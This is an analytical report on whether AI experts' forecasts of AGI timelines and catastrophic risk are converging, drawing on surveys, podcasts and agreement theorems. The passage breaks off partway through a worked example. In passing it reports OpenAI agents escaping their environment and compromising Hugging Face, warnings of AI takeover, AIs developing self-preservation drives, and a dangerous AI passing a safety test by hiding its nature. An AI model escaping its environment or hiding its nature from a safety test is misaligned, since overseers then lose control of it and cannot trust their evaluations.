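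The best-known of these dates comes from *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), which describes in detail how superhuman AI might arrive in 2027. In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, published at the same time, co-author Scott Alexander explained that Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 and that the other authors' medians were later. He suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast" one. Many readers still took 2027 to be the year the group expected. A month after the scenario's publication, Douthat (2025) interviewed Kokotajlo for the *New York Times* in *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse*, under a headline that gave the forecast as 2027.

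A forecaster's most likely year for AGI can come well before their median year. Suppose someone gives AGI a 10% chance of arriving in 2026, 22% in 2027, 17% in 2028, 11% in 2029 and 40% later or never. The most likely year is 2027, but the probabilities through 2028 add up to only 49%, so the median falls in 2029. A reporter who compares that person's old most likely year with their new median will report a two-year delay even if the forecast hasn't changed.

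The AI Futures Project says that several newspapers made this comparison in January 2026. Some also took figures from the website of the group's forecasting model and presented them as Kokotajlo's view. By default, the website showed results based on Lifland's assumptions. The 2034 figure probably came from there, and it appears nowhere in Kokotajlo's published list of AGI medians. Kokotajlo had lengthened his timeline since the previous April, from 2028 to the end of 2030, but by much less than a comparison of 2027 with 2034 suggests.

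The definitions matter because one person's dates for neighboring milestones can be years apart. In January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI was about a year after his median for the Automated Coder, and Lifland's gap was about three years. AGI here means an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, which the group calls Top-Expert-Dominating AI. Kokotajlo's AGI median was 2028 in April 2025, then moved out to the end of 2030, and by April 2026 had come back to about the middle of 2029. Comparing his April 2025 date for AGI with his April 2026 date for the Automated Coder, which was also 2028, would miss those changes.

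Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, lists six events that people may have in mind when they talk about timelines, including the development of a system, its effects on the physical world, the point of no return and a visible AI takeover. The group's 2026 publication *AI 2040* is a proposal for slowing AI development, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an August interview with Kokotajlo, though its title could be mistaken for a prediction. In the same interview, Kokotajlo's median for full automation of AI research was the end of 2028.

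The forecast date changed again in November 2026, after the research organization METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress at about twice its historical rate and that AI itself was responsible for most of the acceleration. Kokotajlo's version of the forecasting group's model had put the chance of AI speeding up progress that much by November at less than 4%. In response, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. They define this roughly as AI so good that a company would rather rely on it alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. Their probabilities for AGI before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%.

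These forecasts assume that nobody substantially slows development on purpose. Someone who shares the group's view of the technology but expects a deliberate slowdown, which many people in the industry were calling for in late 2026, would give a later date.

### Kokotajlo and Erdil

Later that month Patel (2026), who hosts a popular technology podcast, brought Kokotajlo together with Ege Erdil, a Google DeepMind researcher known for longer timelines, in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*. Patel had expected a debate but found that the two agreed on much more than he had thought.

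Patel says Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about how likely it is that an intelligence explosion will produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. He puts Kokotajlo above 50% and Erdil at around 20%. In the conversation, Erdil himself gave 10% to 20% over the next three years (to late 2029) for a "software-only singularity". In this scenario, AI keeps finding more efficient ways to do AI research with a fixed stock of computing power, until perhaps ten years of progress happen in six months. Someone could doubt this and still think that AI will overtake human experts by some slower route.

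The gap between Kokotajlo's and Erdil's probabilities is not wide for two people who have had a reputation for disagreeing about almost everything to do with timelines, and Patel reports that both men consider it fairly small. On the odds scale, 50% is 1 to 1, 20% is 1 to 4 and 10% is 1 to 9, so Kokotajlo's odds are at least four to nine times Erdil's. A single piece of evidence that both men considered ten times more probable if an explosion is coming than if it isn't would move Erdil past Kokotajlo's current probability.

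It is harder to say how far each has moved. The first chapter of Erdil's 2025 interview with Patel is titled "AGI will take another 3 decades". Erdil had already argued for long timelines, against his colleague Matthew Barnett, in Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI Timelines*. The forum post *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* puts Erdil at 30 to 35 years or more and Barnett at 10 to 15 years until AI drives substantial economic growth, though the person who posted it had not listened to the recording. According to Patel, by November 2026 Erdil's median for full automation, a different milestone, was 2040.

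| | Spring 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | AGI: median 2028 | Full automation of AI research: slightly more likely than not in 2027 |
| Erdil | AGI: about three decades away | Full automation: median 2040 |
| Gap | About 27 years | 12 to 13 years |
| Ratio of waiting times | About 9 | About 13 |

On these figures, the two men's forecasts are now much closer in years but no closer as a ratio. Both rows of the comparison are rough. A chapter title is a poor record of a forecast, since "three decades" could easily mean 20 years to one milestone and 35 to another. In the later column, the two men also give dates for different events. Kokotajlo expects some delay between automating AI research and automating everything else, so part of the remaining gap would exist even if they agreed completely. If Erdil had a more exact date in mind in 2025 for the same milestone as in 2026,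 his forecast may have changed by far less than 15 years.

The change in what they agree about is easier to see. Patel reports that both think the situation is extreme enough to need a workable plan, whoever is right about the odds, and that both think the United States should stop antagonizing China if the plan is likely to need a treaty. They still disagree about how well very powerful AI would treat people and about whether it is too early to pause AI development, as Erdil thinks.

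They also made predictions that can soon be checked. Kokotajlo expects superintelligence in 2027. Erdil expects that by then AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. If nothing close to superintelligence has arrived by the end of 2027, Kokotajlo will have to lengthen his timeline, which may close the gap between his forecast and Erdil's.

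A host can misstate a guest's position even when the guest is in the room. Patel opened by saying Kokotajlo thought AI would probably kill everyone within a few years, and Kokotajlo corrected him, saying people would probably lose control of AI unless companies slowed down substantially. An analyst who relied only on the introduction would have recorded a view Kokotajlo doesn't hold.

### Company heads and skeptics

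The heads of AI companies often speak about timelines but seldom give probabilities. Kokotajlo and colleagues noted in *AI 2027* that the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, which means before about April 2030. The three may have defined AGI differently, so their predictions may agree less than they appear to. An executive who says "within five years" in 2025 and repeats it in 2026 has also postponed the deadline by a year without changing the wording.

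Some statements give a date for what AGI would make possible. Wilkins (2025), in *Google DeepMind CEO Says AI Will Let Us "Colonize the Galaxy"*, reported that Demis Hassabis expected AGI to let people start colonizing the galaxy in 2030. Read literally, this implies AGI by 2030, but it shouldn't be recorded as his median forecast. Greg Brockman's announcement that AGI had arrived is just as hard to record, because he may have thought an earlier forecast had come true or may have been using an easier standard. Although executives' statements are imprecise, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that company leaders had been only a little too optimistic over the previous 18 months.

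Skeptics' forecasts are even harder to chart. Yann LeCun, for many years Meta's chief AI scientist, is well known for arguing that large language models will not lead to human-level intelligence. But in an October 2024 talk he said that the alternative he favored would take years to get working, "if not a decade". Taken at face value, that would mean the mid-2030s or sooner, earlier than Erdil's 2040 for full automation and much earlier than the LEAP experts' 2050 for AGI. LeCun disagrees with company heads mainly about which methods will work, so he could be right about that and still agree with some of them about the date.

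Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect the economic effects of AI to take decades because people and organizations adopt technology slowly. Their 2025 essay, *AI as Normal Technology*, is the best-known alternative to *AI 2027*. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a talk to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan (2026) defended this framework "unless and until there is some future discontinuity", such as AI that improves itself. He took that possibility seriously but argued that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work.

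Narayanan's position doesn't include a date or need one. Kokotajlo's central claim is about what happens after AI can automate AI research, which is where Narayanan says his own framework might stop applying. Narayanan could accept Kokotajlo's date for the Superhuman AI Researcher and still reject most of what Kokotajlo expects afterward. A chart of AGI dates would leave Narayanan out, much as some analysts leave out people who answer "never", and the remaining forecasters would look more united.

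### Laboratories and universities

For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 researchers for 40 to 60 minutes each in August and September 2025. Seven worked at leading AI companies, four had done so before, nine were at universities, and the rest worked at other companies or nonprofits. They were all given the same definition of an intelligence explosion, in which AI develops better AI, faster each time, until the process no longer needs people.

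Researchers largely agreed on the early steps. Seventeen described AI becoming very good at coding, then at running parts of research projects, then at research as a whole. Only two clearly dismissed the idea that AI could recursively improve itself. But most staff at the leading companies saw a fairly clear path from existing systems to automated research, while academics more often saw major obstacles that would require new ideas.

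Fifteen of the 25 distinguished running experiments from choosing which ones are worth running, and people on both sides often expected choosing to be harder for AI. One doctoral student argued that nobody can identify a groundbreaking idea in advance, so there is little to train a system on. Two others thought AI would produce plenty of ideas but struggle to pick out the good ones. Eleven mentioned limited computing power, which some saw as an engineering problem and others as a possible barrier to explosive growth.

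The participants explained the divide in several ways. A company researcher attributed it to firsthand experience, having watched one objection after another turn out to be wrong. Company employees discuss these scenarios regularly, and their leaders encourage it. One participant said an academic who raised the subject risked being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a professor described skepticism as part of academic culture. Others said that believers leave universities to join the companies, and that companies have investors to impress.

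These explanations have different implications for convergence. If company staff have seen better evidence, academics should move toward their view as that evidence becomes public. If believers are moving from universities to companies, the gap will grow even if nobody changes their mind, because each move raises the share of believers at companies and lowers it at universities. Pressure from funders or employers could keep the groups apart whatever the evidence shows. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations because Field and colleagues spoke to each person only once.

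The sample is also small and far from random. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations, and looked for contrasting views. Suppose that six of the seven company researchers and four of the nine academics had seen a clear path. If affiliation made no difference, chance would still produce a gap at least that large in the same direction about 12% of the time. Not everyone fit the pattern, either. One professor saw no obstacle to automating the work of a doctoral student, and one company researcher expected change to be gradual.

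The similarity between professions' forecasts on the LEAP panel doesn't necessarily contradict the interviews. LEAP's early questions were mostly about products, adoption and scientific results, while the interviews were about whether AI research could accelerate itself. The panel also has few members from leading laboratories, so it is poorly suited to detecting a gap between their views and everyone else's.

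### Who gets heard

Public statements come only from people who chose to speak and whom someone chose to quote. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 researchers expect AGI before 2035 and 800 expect it later. If half of the early group speaks publicly but only one in 20 of the late group does, there are 100 early speakers and 40 late ones. The early group makes up 71% of the speakers, so its view looks like the majority view, although only 20% of researchers hold it. If twice as many of the late group later speak, the early share falls to 56%, and opinion seems to have shifted even though nobody has changed their mind.

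People are also more likely to publish when their view changes. After the METR report in November 2026, the AI Futures Project announced its new forecasts within weeks, while researchers who read the report and kept their old dates had little reason to write about it. Mowshowitz did write about it, but still put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worried that some people were overreacting.

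The discussion on Patel's podcast that month was well informed, but the views of Patel and his three guests left out most of the range of expert opinion. In *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), the alignment researcher gave a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, superintelligence capable of overthrowing the government could exist within a year. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel defended his own expectation of superintelligence by 2030, after a year and a half of stressing how poorly AI models learn on the job. The other two guests were Kokotajlo and Erdil. Erdil was the most cautious of the four, but his median of 2040 for full automation is ten years earlier than the LEAP experts' median for AGI, even though AGI requires hardly any physical work. The LEAP experts answered in the spring, before the METR report, so some may have changed their forecasts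 since.

Debates add their own bias, because hosts look for guests who disagree. Bankless' *AI DEBATE* (2025) matched Kokotajlo with Narayanan, and the choices in its title were "runaway superintelligence" and "normal technology". A researcher who expects AGI around 2040 and moderate disruption makes a poor opponent for either. An audience that hears mainly such pairs could easily conclude that the field has split into two camps. The same pairs can later create an impression of convergence, since two people chosen because their views are unusually far apart have more room to move closer than further apart.

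An analyst could reduce these problems by drawing names at random from a major conference's author list and searching for everything those people have said about timelines. Most will have said nothing in public. Asking them directly would show how much their views differ from those of the people who usually get quoted.

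## Whether views on catastrophic risk are converging or splitting

Between mid-2022 and late 2023, AI researchers' average probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%, even though their pooled date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier. There is less evidence on risk than on timelines because few organizations have asked the same risk question twice.

### Conference authors since 2016

In the 2016, 2022 and 2023 surveys, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point, then asked them to divide 100% probability among five long-run outcomes for humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". Zhang and colleagues asked a similar question in 2019. The table shows the answers for "extremely bad".

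| Survey | Median | Mean | Share giving at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 5% | – | – |
| 2019 | 2% | – | – |
| 2022 | 5% | 14% | 48% |
| 2023 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority of respondents gave very high probabilities. The published shares limit how high those respondents' average could have been. In 2023, 42% of respondents gave less than 5%, 20% gave at least 5% but less than 10%, and 38% gave 10% or more. Respondents below 10% contributed between 1 and 4 percentage points to the mean of 9%, so those at 10% or more must have averaged between about 13% and 21%. The same calculation for 2022 gives an average of 24% to 29%. A smaller share of respondents gave 10% or more in 2023 than in 2022, and their average answer was lower.

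The 5-point fall in the mean is unlikely to be due to chance. If individual answers had a standard deviation of 20 points, the difference between the two means would have a standard error of about 0.9 points. The spread of opinion in percentage points therefore probably narrowed, because high answers account for much of it. Whether the spread also narrowed in log odds is unknown, because the published figures don't separate answers of 0.1% from answers of 2%.

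The constant median is weaker evidence of stable opinion than it looks, because many people answer exactly 5%. In 2023, the median would probably have stayed at 5% even if another 7% of respondents had dropped below it, or if another 11% had moved up to 10%.

Each respondent also received one of three questions about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause they named and in whether they set a time limit.

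| Cause and time limit | Median, 2022 | Median, 2023 | Share giving at least 10%, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| "future AI advances" | 5% | 5% | 47% |
| "human inability to control future advanced AI systems" | 10% | 10% | 51% |
| "future AI advances", "within the next 100 years" | Not asked | 5% | 41% |

The question about losing control has the highest median, which looks contradictory because losing control is only one of the ways AI advances could cause extinction. But the share of people who gave at least 10% was only four points higher than for the general question, a difference that chance could produce. The median jumped from one round number to the next because those four points took the share past one half.

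The means for these three questions ranged from about 14% to 19% in 2023, compared with 9% for "extremely bad" outcomes in the same survey. That is odd, because "extremely bad" is the broader category and its question assumes that HLMI exists. Respondents had to divide 100% among five outcomes, which probably kept the 9% down. This wording effect is at least as large as the fall between 2022 and 2023.

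### Criticism of the questions

Some of the people invited to answer these questions objected to them. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, said he declined to take part after reading the 2023 questions. He objected to having to assume that HLMI will be built, and doubted that most respondents were "performing a careful risk analysis". Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part but regretted it because the questions didn't say how AI would cause extinction. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face pointed out that the organizers had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Other critics noted that AI Impacts had received money from funders connected to effective altruism.

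In *FAQ: Expert Survey on Progress in AI methodology*, Katja Grace replies to the suspicion of bias. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", and about 95% of those who answered any question reached the end. Even if everyone who dropped out or skipped the extinction question had been among the least concerned, the median answer would still have been 5%. The median was also 5% among respondents who had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines, and such people are unlikely to have taken the survey because they fear extinction.

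This is a good answer to the charge that activists produced the 5% figure, but it does little to answer Dietterich and may even support him. If people who can hardly remember thinking about the subject give the same median as everyone else, 5% may just be what people write when they think something is unlikely but don't want to dismiss it.

People may also write 5% when they mean a tiny fraction of 1%. In one experiment, members of the public gave estimates of AI risk nearly a million times lower after seeing examples of rare events, such as death by lightning. Grace doubts that this explains the researchers' answers, because someone rounding a tiny number to a whole percentage would write 0% or 1%. Researchers who had thought more about the subject also gave similar or somewhat higher figures.

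Grace concedes that nobody knows how much of the 5% refers to human extinction. The questions also cover permanent disempowerment, and some respondents mentioned other disasters in their comments. Headlines about a 5% chance that AI wipes out humanity therefore overstate what respondents said.

### Are there two camps?

The clearest claim that experts have split into camps comes from Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) Severin Field emailed 1,090 people with machine-learning experience and received 111 responses, about two-thirds of them from academics. Only about ten came from safety researchers, most of whom had taken part in the same fellowship program. Respondents rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). These are the average ratings for four of them:

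| Statement | All | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 3.13 | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn AIs off if they behave badly | 2.76 | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Advanced AIs will develop self-preservation drives | 3.39 | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 3.92 | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

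Field concludes that experts hold one of two worldviews. Some see AI as a tool that people can control, and others see it as an agent that people can't control. The first group also tends to want AGI sooner.

However, Field found clusters of statements, not clusters of people. The analysis linked statements whose ratings had a correlation of at least 0.25. It shows that people who think the risks are overstated also tend to think that AIs can be switched off, but many people could still hold views in between. Similarly, height and shoe size are correlated even though most people are of medium height.

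The spread of the ratings doesn't settle whether respondents were split. Ratings of whether risks are overstated had a standard deviation of 1.19. It would have been 2 if half the respondents had strongly agreed and half had strongly disagreed, so the sample wasn't divided between the extremes. But it would have been only 1 if half had chosen "agree" and half "disagree", so a milder split is possible. A chart of the individual ratings would show whether there was one.

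Some respondents don't fit neatly into either worldview. Across the sample, 77% agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. These shares add up to 120%, so at least about 20% of respondents must have agreed with both.

Field also found that the least concerned respondents knew the least about AI safety. Of all respondents, 63% had at most heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AIs with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same intermediate ones, such as keeping themselves running. A third had at most heard of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making AI pursue the goals its developers intend.

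Field suggests that AI safety communication should start by teaching the concepts. If ignorance keeps people unconcerned, their estimates should rise toward those of safety researchers as the ideas spread. But people who already worry about AI have more reason to read about it, and in that case teaching the terms might change few minds. Grace and colleagues found a similar pattern in a much larger survey, but their result doesn't establish the direction of cause either. The safety researchers in Field's sample knew slightly less than their colleagues about some standard machine-learning methods.

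### What worries researchers most

In their mid-2024 survey, O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" instead of asking for probabilities. They received 3,718 written answers and sorted them into 51 categories, assigning up to three to each answer. Only 3.4% of answers named existential risk. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). The team's summary for Responsible AI UK is headlined "Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI? Our survey suggests not".

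The low figure for existential risk partly reflects the number of categories. The team counted worries about alignment and control (4.0%), advanced AI (2.0%), unspecified safety problems (1.6%) and disempowerment (1.0%) separately. Together with existential risk, these account for up to 12% of answers, more than any single category on the list. That total probably overstates concern about catastrophe, since someone who worries about alignment may be thinking of a biased hiring system. Combining categories would also raise the totals for other concerns. Nearly a quarter of the answers mentioned some kind of misuse, overuse or uncritical use.

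The question also doesn't fully support the headline. A person's greatest worry needn't be their only serious one, and people may well choose a likely harm over a much worse but less likely one. Grace and colleagues found a similar ranking when they asked about concern in 2023. Of their 11 scenarios, the spread of false information drew the most concern, with 86% of respondents calling it a substantial or extreme worry. A catastrophe caused by a powerful AI with badly set goals ranked seventh by the share of respondents who were extremely concerned.

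Both surveys also found optimism about AI. In the London survey, 87% thought AI's benefits match or outweigh its risks. In the 2023 survey, 68% thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, but almost half of that group still gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

One researcher could easily hold views that fit most of the results that seem to conflict. A professor might give AI a 5% chance of causing extinction, worry most about propaganda, and think that newspapers exaggerate the danger but that the field should study it. Grace and colleagues would count this professor among the majority who give extinction at least a 5% chance. O'Donovan and colleagues would count the professor among the 97% who don't name extinction as their main worry, and Field would record agreement with both of the seemingly contradictory statements.

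### People who work on the risk

People who work on existential risk professionally give the highest estimates. In February 2026, the organizers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for leaders in that field, asked attendees for the probability of "human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100". The 59 people who agreed to share their answers gave a median of 25% and a mean of 34%. The middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%, and the full range was 5% to 95%. Nine people gave 70% or more.

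The question covered every cause, not just AI, and people who do this work are self-selected, so the median is weak evidence of what AI experts in general think.

The spread in risk estimates is more informative, because the same people largely agreed about timelines. They defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy, and the middle half of their median dates fell between 2031 and 2036. Their risk estimates varied more widely, with the odds at the upper quartile (1 to 1) about six times those at the lower quartile (about 1 to 6).

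People who expected AGI sooner tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25. Squared, that means differences in timelines accounted for roughly 6% of the variance in risk estimates. If they all agreed on a date for AGI, nearly all of their disagreement about risk would probably remain.

Some of that disagreement was about the meaning of "disempowerment". One respondent wouldn't apply the word to a future in which human preferences still had a major influence, even if humans as they are today were gone. Another gave extinction less than a 10% chance but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, and added that such a future might not be bad. Two people could expect the same future and give very different probabilities because only one would call it disempowerment.

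### Forecasts that depend on the speed of progress

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panelists about a catastrophe in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of the world's population within five years. This is a lower bar than extinction, but it leaves out disempowerment without mass death. Panelists gave separate probabilities for slow and rapid AI progress by 2030. The median expert's answers were:

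| Catastrophe by | If progress is slow | If progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

The median estimate of the chance of a catastrophe of that size from any cause by 2100 was 15% if AI progress is rapid. The institute also calculated the share of total risk that each expert attributed to AI. The median share was 67% with rapid progress and about 30% with slow progress.

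These forecasts suggest that disagreement about speed can't account for most of the disagreement about risk. Someone who shared the median expert's views on the consequences would put the risk by 2100 at 2% if they were certain that progress would be slow, and at 10% if they were certain it would be rapid. Other things being equal, uncertainty about speed can only produce answers between those figures. The summit attendees' answers ranged far more widely, although they concerned a different event.

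In their explanations, optimistic and pessimistic panelists agreed that faster progress raises the risk because it leaves society less time to adapt. They also disagreed about whether a disaster would grow large enough to kill a tenth of humanity, and some expected smaller disasters to lead to protective laws first.

Panelists also estimated the probability of a much smaller event, in which AI causes at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median was 62% among experts, 70% among superforecasters and 35% among the public. Superforecasters gave this event a higher probability than experts did, even though they have given extinction far lower probabilities than AI specialists in the past. People can agree that AI will probably cause a serious accident and still disagree about whether it could end civilization.

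The institute's summary gives no quartiles for the catastrophe forecasts, and there is no earlier round to compare them with.

### Warnings from inside the laboratories

*AI researchers say industry is 'gambling with our lives'* (Chivers, 2026) reports that Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that the industry had not grasped the "civilizational stakes" of rushing toward superintelligence. According to Common Dreams, Coxon also said that many colleagues privately feared AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, called the risk from present models low but said that researchers "earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" if development continues.

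Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind put the chance of human extinction at no less than 10% and called that "ridiculously high", according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. At a summit in October, Alex Turner, formerly of DeepMind, put the chance that AI kills humanity within ten years at one in three, according to EconoTimes' *Alex Turner Puts AI’s 10-Year Risk of Killing Humanity*. Turner added that the outcome "depends on what we do next", so his figure isn't a forecast of what happens if people follow his advice.

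Paul Christiano, who helped pioneer the training of AI with human feedback, issued two warnings that autumn. In September he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). In November, at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto, he spoke of "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", Forbes Australia reported. It is unclear whether his estimate rose, although the second warning sounds stronger, because "meaningful" and "high" could both describe 20%, or could mark a move from 5% to 50%. The warnings also describe different events, since people could lose control of AI without an AI taking over, and could survive either.

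There were good reasons for concern to grow. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported that by September, OpenAI agents had escaped their intended environment and compromised Hugging Face, and that OpenAI had paused parts of its frontier development in response. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, wrote that a real loss of control was "entirely possible if we do not act".

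*The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) describes the mood in the industry as "growing alarm". But more public warnings don't prove that private estimates of risk rose. Coxon's remark about colleagues' private fears implies that many of them were already worried, and a well-known resignation makes it easier for people to say what they already thought.

### Agreeing on what to do

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which asked the American government to support an international effort to develop tools for controlling the pace of automated AI research. It also described "a real risk" that capabilities could accelerate beyond human understanding or control. Fortune (2026) reported that one of the signatories' main concerns was that AI systems might design their own successors while pursuing goals their developers didn't intend.

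The statement contains no probability, and signatories' comments suggest they signed for different reasons. Shengjia Zhao wrote that the companies are "very close" to AI that exceeds the best people on almost every measure of intelligence. Laura Weidinger's comment was conditional, beginning "If it's true that AI will be as transformational as electricity". John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, signed partly to make it widely known that coordination might be necessary.

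A simple calculation shows how people with very different estimates can support the same policy. Let p be someone's probability of catastrophe, L the loss it would cause, r the fraction of the risk that a policy removes, and c the policy's cost. The policy is worthwhile if

p × r × L > c, or p > c / (r × L)

Suppose a catastrophe would destroy 1,000 units of value. Developing tools to slow AI uses 1 unit and removes a tenth of the risk, so it is worthwhile for anyone who puts the risk above 1 / (0.1 × 1,000) = 1%. A long pause gives up 100 units and removes half of the risk, so it is worthwhile only for those who put the risk above 100 / (0.5 × 1,000) = 20%. Three people who put the risk at 2%, 10% and 40% would all support the tools, but only the person at 40% would support the pause.

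If a treaty reduced the loss from the pause to 40 units, the threshold would fall to 8%, and the person at 10% would also support the pause. Support would rise from one person to two without anyone changing their estimate of the risk.

People with the same estimate can also favor opposite policies. Axios reports that the Trump administration regards slowing down as a threat in itself because it believes China wouldn't pause. In the formula, someone who believes that will give a unilateral pause a very low r and a high c, and may oppose it even with a p of 40%.

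In a survey on AI and national security by the Institute for Security and Technology, 93% of the experts who responded favored some regulatory standard, and 85% wanted oversight in place before AI systems reach the capabilities in question. But they were divided on whether operators could regain control of a rogue AI built for cyber operations. About half said it depended entirely on how people had set the system up, and the rest split almost evenly between those who were somewhat confident and those who weren't.

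The share of conference authors who thought society should give AI safety research a higher priority rose from 49% in 2016 to 68% in 2022 and 70% in 2023. Their median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in all three surveys. They were much more divided over whether AI should slow down. When Grace and colleagues asked them in 2023 what speed of progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, 35% chose a slower pace, 27% the current one and 39% a faster one.

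By November 2026, more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favored slowing or stopping frontier development, according to *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026). This result isn't directly comparable with the earlier figure of 35%, because the questions were different and "AI researchers" could mean conference authors, company staff or safety specialists.

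Field's results show how much the mix of respondents matters. When asked when people should build AGI, 49% of academics, 36% of industry staff and 75% of safety researchers chose "eventually, but not soon" or "never". In a sample split equally between academics and industry staff, just over 42% would have chosen one of those answers. Replacing the industry staff with safety researchers would have raised the share to 62%, so the choice of whom to invite could determine whether a survey finds a majority for slowing down.

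### Which pattern fits

The evidence for convergence comes from surveys of conference authors, whose highest estimates of catastrophic risk fell between 2022 and 2023. This evidence is modest, because disagreement narrowed in percentage points but not necessarily in log odds, and the data stop three years before the warnings of 2026. Grace ran the survey again in 2024, so an analyst with the individual answers could check whether the high estimates kept falling.

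The evidence for polarization is weaker. Safety researchers see more danger than most of their colleagues, but no survey has shown that gap growing. In 2023, 64% of conference authors gave some probability to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes, so most don't seem to belong to a camp. The summit attendees' answers included a second, smaller cluster at 50% and above, but that could easily be an accident, since there were only 59 attendees and many probably favored round numbers.

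For 2026, a parallel shift toward higher risk is the most plausible pattern, though nobody has measured it. Many forecasters now expect faster progress than they did a year ago, and LEAP's experts consider a catastrophe about five times more likely by 2100 if progress is rapid than if it is slow. Two forecasters who responded to the same news would both have raised their estimates. In this invented example, the news raises the chance of rapid progress from 20% to 60%:

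| | Forecaster A | Forecaster B |
|---|---|---|
| Risk if progress is slow | 0.2% | 20% |
| Risk if progress is rapid | 1% | 60% |
| Overall risk before the news | 0.36% | 28% |
| Overall risk after the news | 0.68% | 44% |

The gap between A and B grows from about 28 to 43 percentage points, but B's odds rise only from 108 to 115 times A's, so their log odds move in the same direction by almost the same amount. Neither has changed their mind about how dangerous rapid progress would be.

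## Whether argument and evidence bring forecasters together

Forecasters who hear the same news can still disagree as much as before. They might come to agree if they explained their reasons to each other or waited for more evidence. Mathematicians have worked out conditions under which each of these would lead to agreement, and the Forecasting Research Institute has twice spent months having people who disagree about AI risk debate each other.

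### What the agreement theorems require

In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that two people can't knowingly hold different probabilities for the same event if:

- they had the same probabilities before either learned anything (a common prior);
- both update by Bayes' rule;
- their current probabilities are common knowledge, meaning that both know the two figures, both know that the other knows them, and so on.

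Two forecasters who start from the same probability can come to agree without showing each other their evidence, because each can infer something about the other's evidence from the probability the other states. Suppose both start with a 20% chance of an AI catastrophe, or odds of 1 to 4. One sees evidence that is four times as likely if a catastrophe is coming, and moves to 50%. The other sees separate evidence that is half as likely if one is coming, and moves to 11%. When they compare figures, each can work out how strong the other's evidence was, and both arrive at odds of 0.25 × 4 × 0.5 = 0.5, or a probability of 33%.

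The method fails if the forecasters started from different probabilities. They could still pool their evidence, but the same evidence would lead them to different answers.

David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that people who start from different probabilities but see the same record of events will almost certainly converge in their predictions about what comes next as that record grows without limit. The theorem assumes that they update by Bayes' rule and that neither rules out something the other considers possible.

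The condition about ruling things out is stricter than it sounds. If one person is certain that a coin lands heads 50% of the time and another is certain that it lands heads 60% of the time, they will never converge. Both think any finite run of tosses is possible, but each rules out the long-run average that the other expects. The theorem also puts no limit on how long agreement takes, so it could come too late to be useful.

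### When the same evidence drives people apart

People can also agree about the main question and disagree about what the evidence means. In this invented example, Ana and Ben both think there is a 50% chance that a new AI is dangerous. Its developers run a safety test, and Ana and Ben agree on how likely each kind of AI is to pass:

| Kind of AI | Chance of passing |
|---|---|
| Harmless | 60% |
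| Dangerous and unable to hide it | 20% |
| Dangerous and able to hide it | 100% |

They differ only about hiding. Ana thinks a dangerous AI would have a 10% chance of being able to hide, and Ben thinks 90%.

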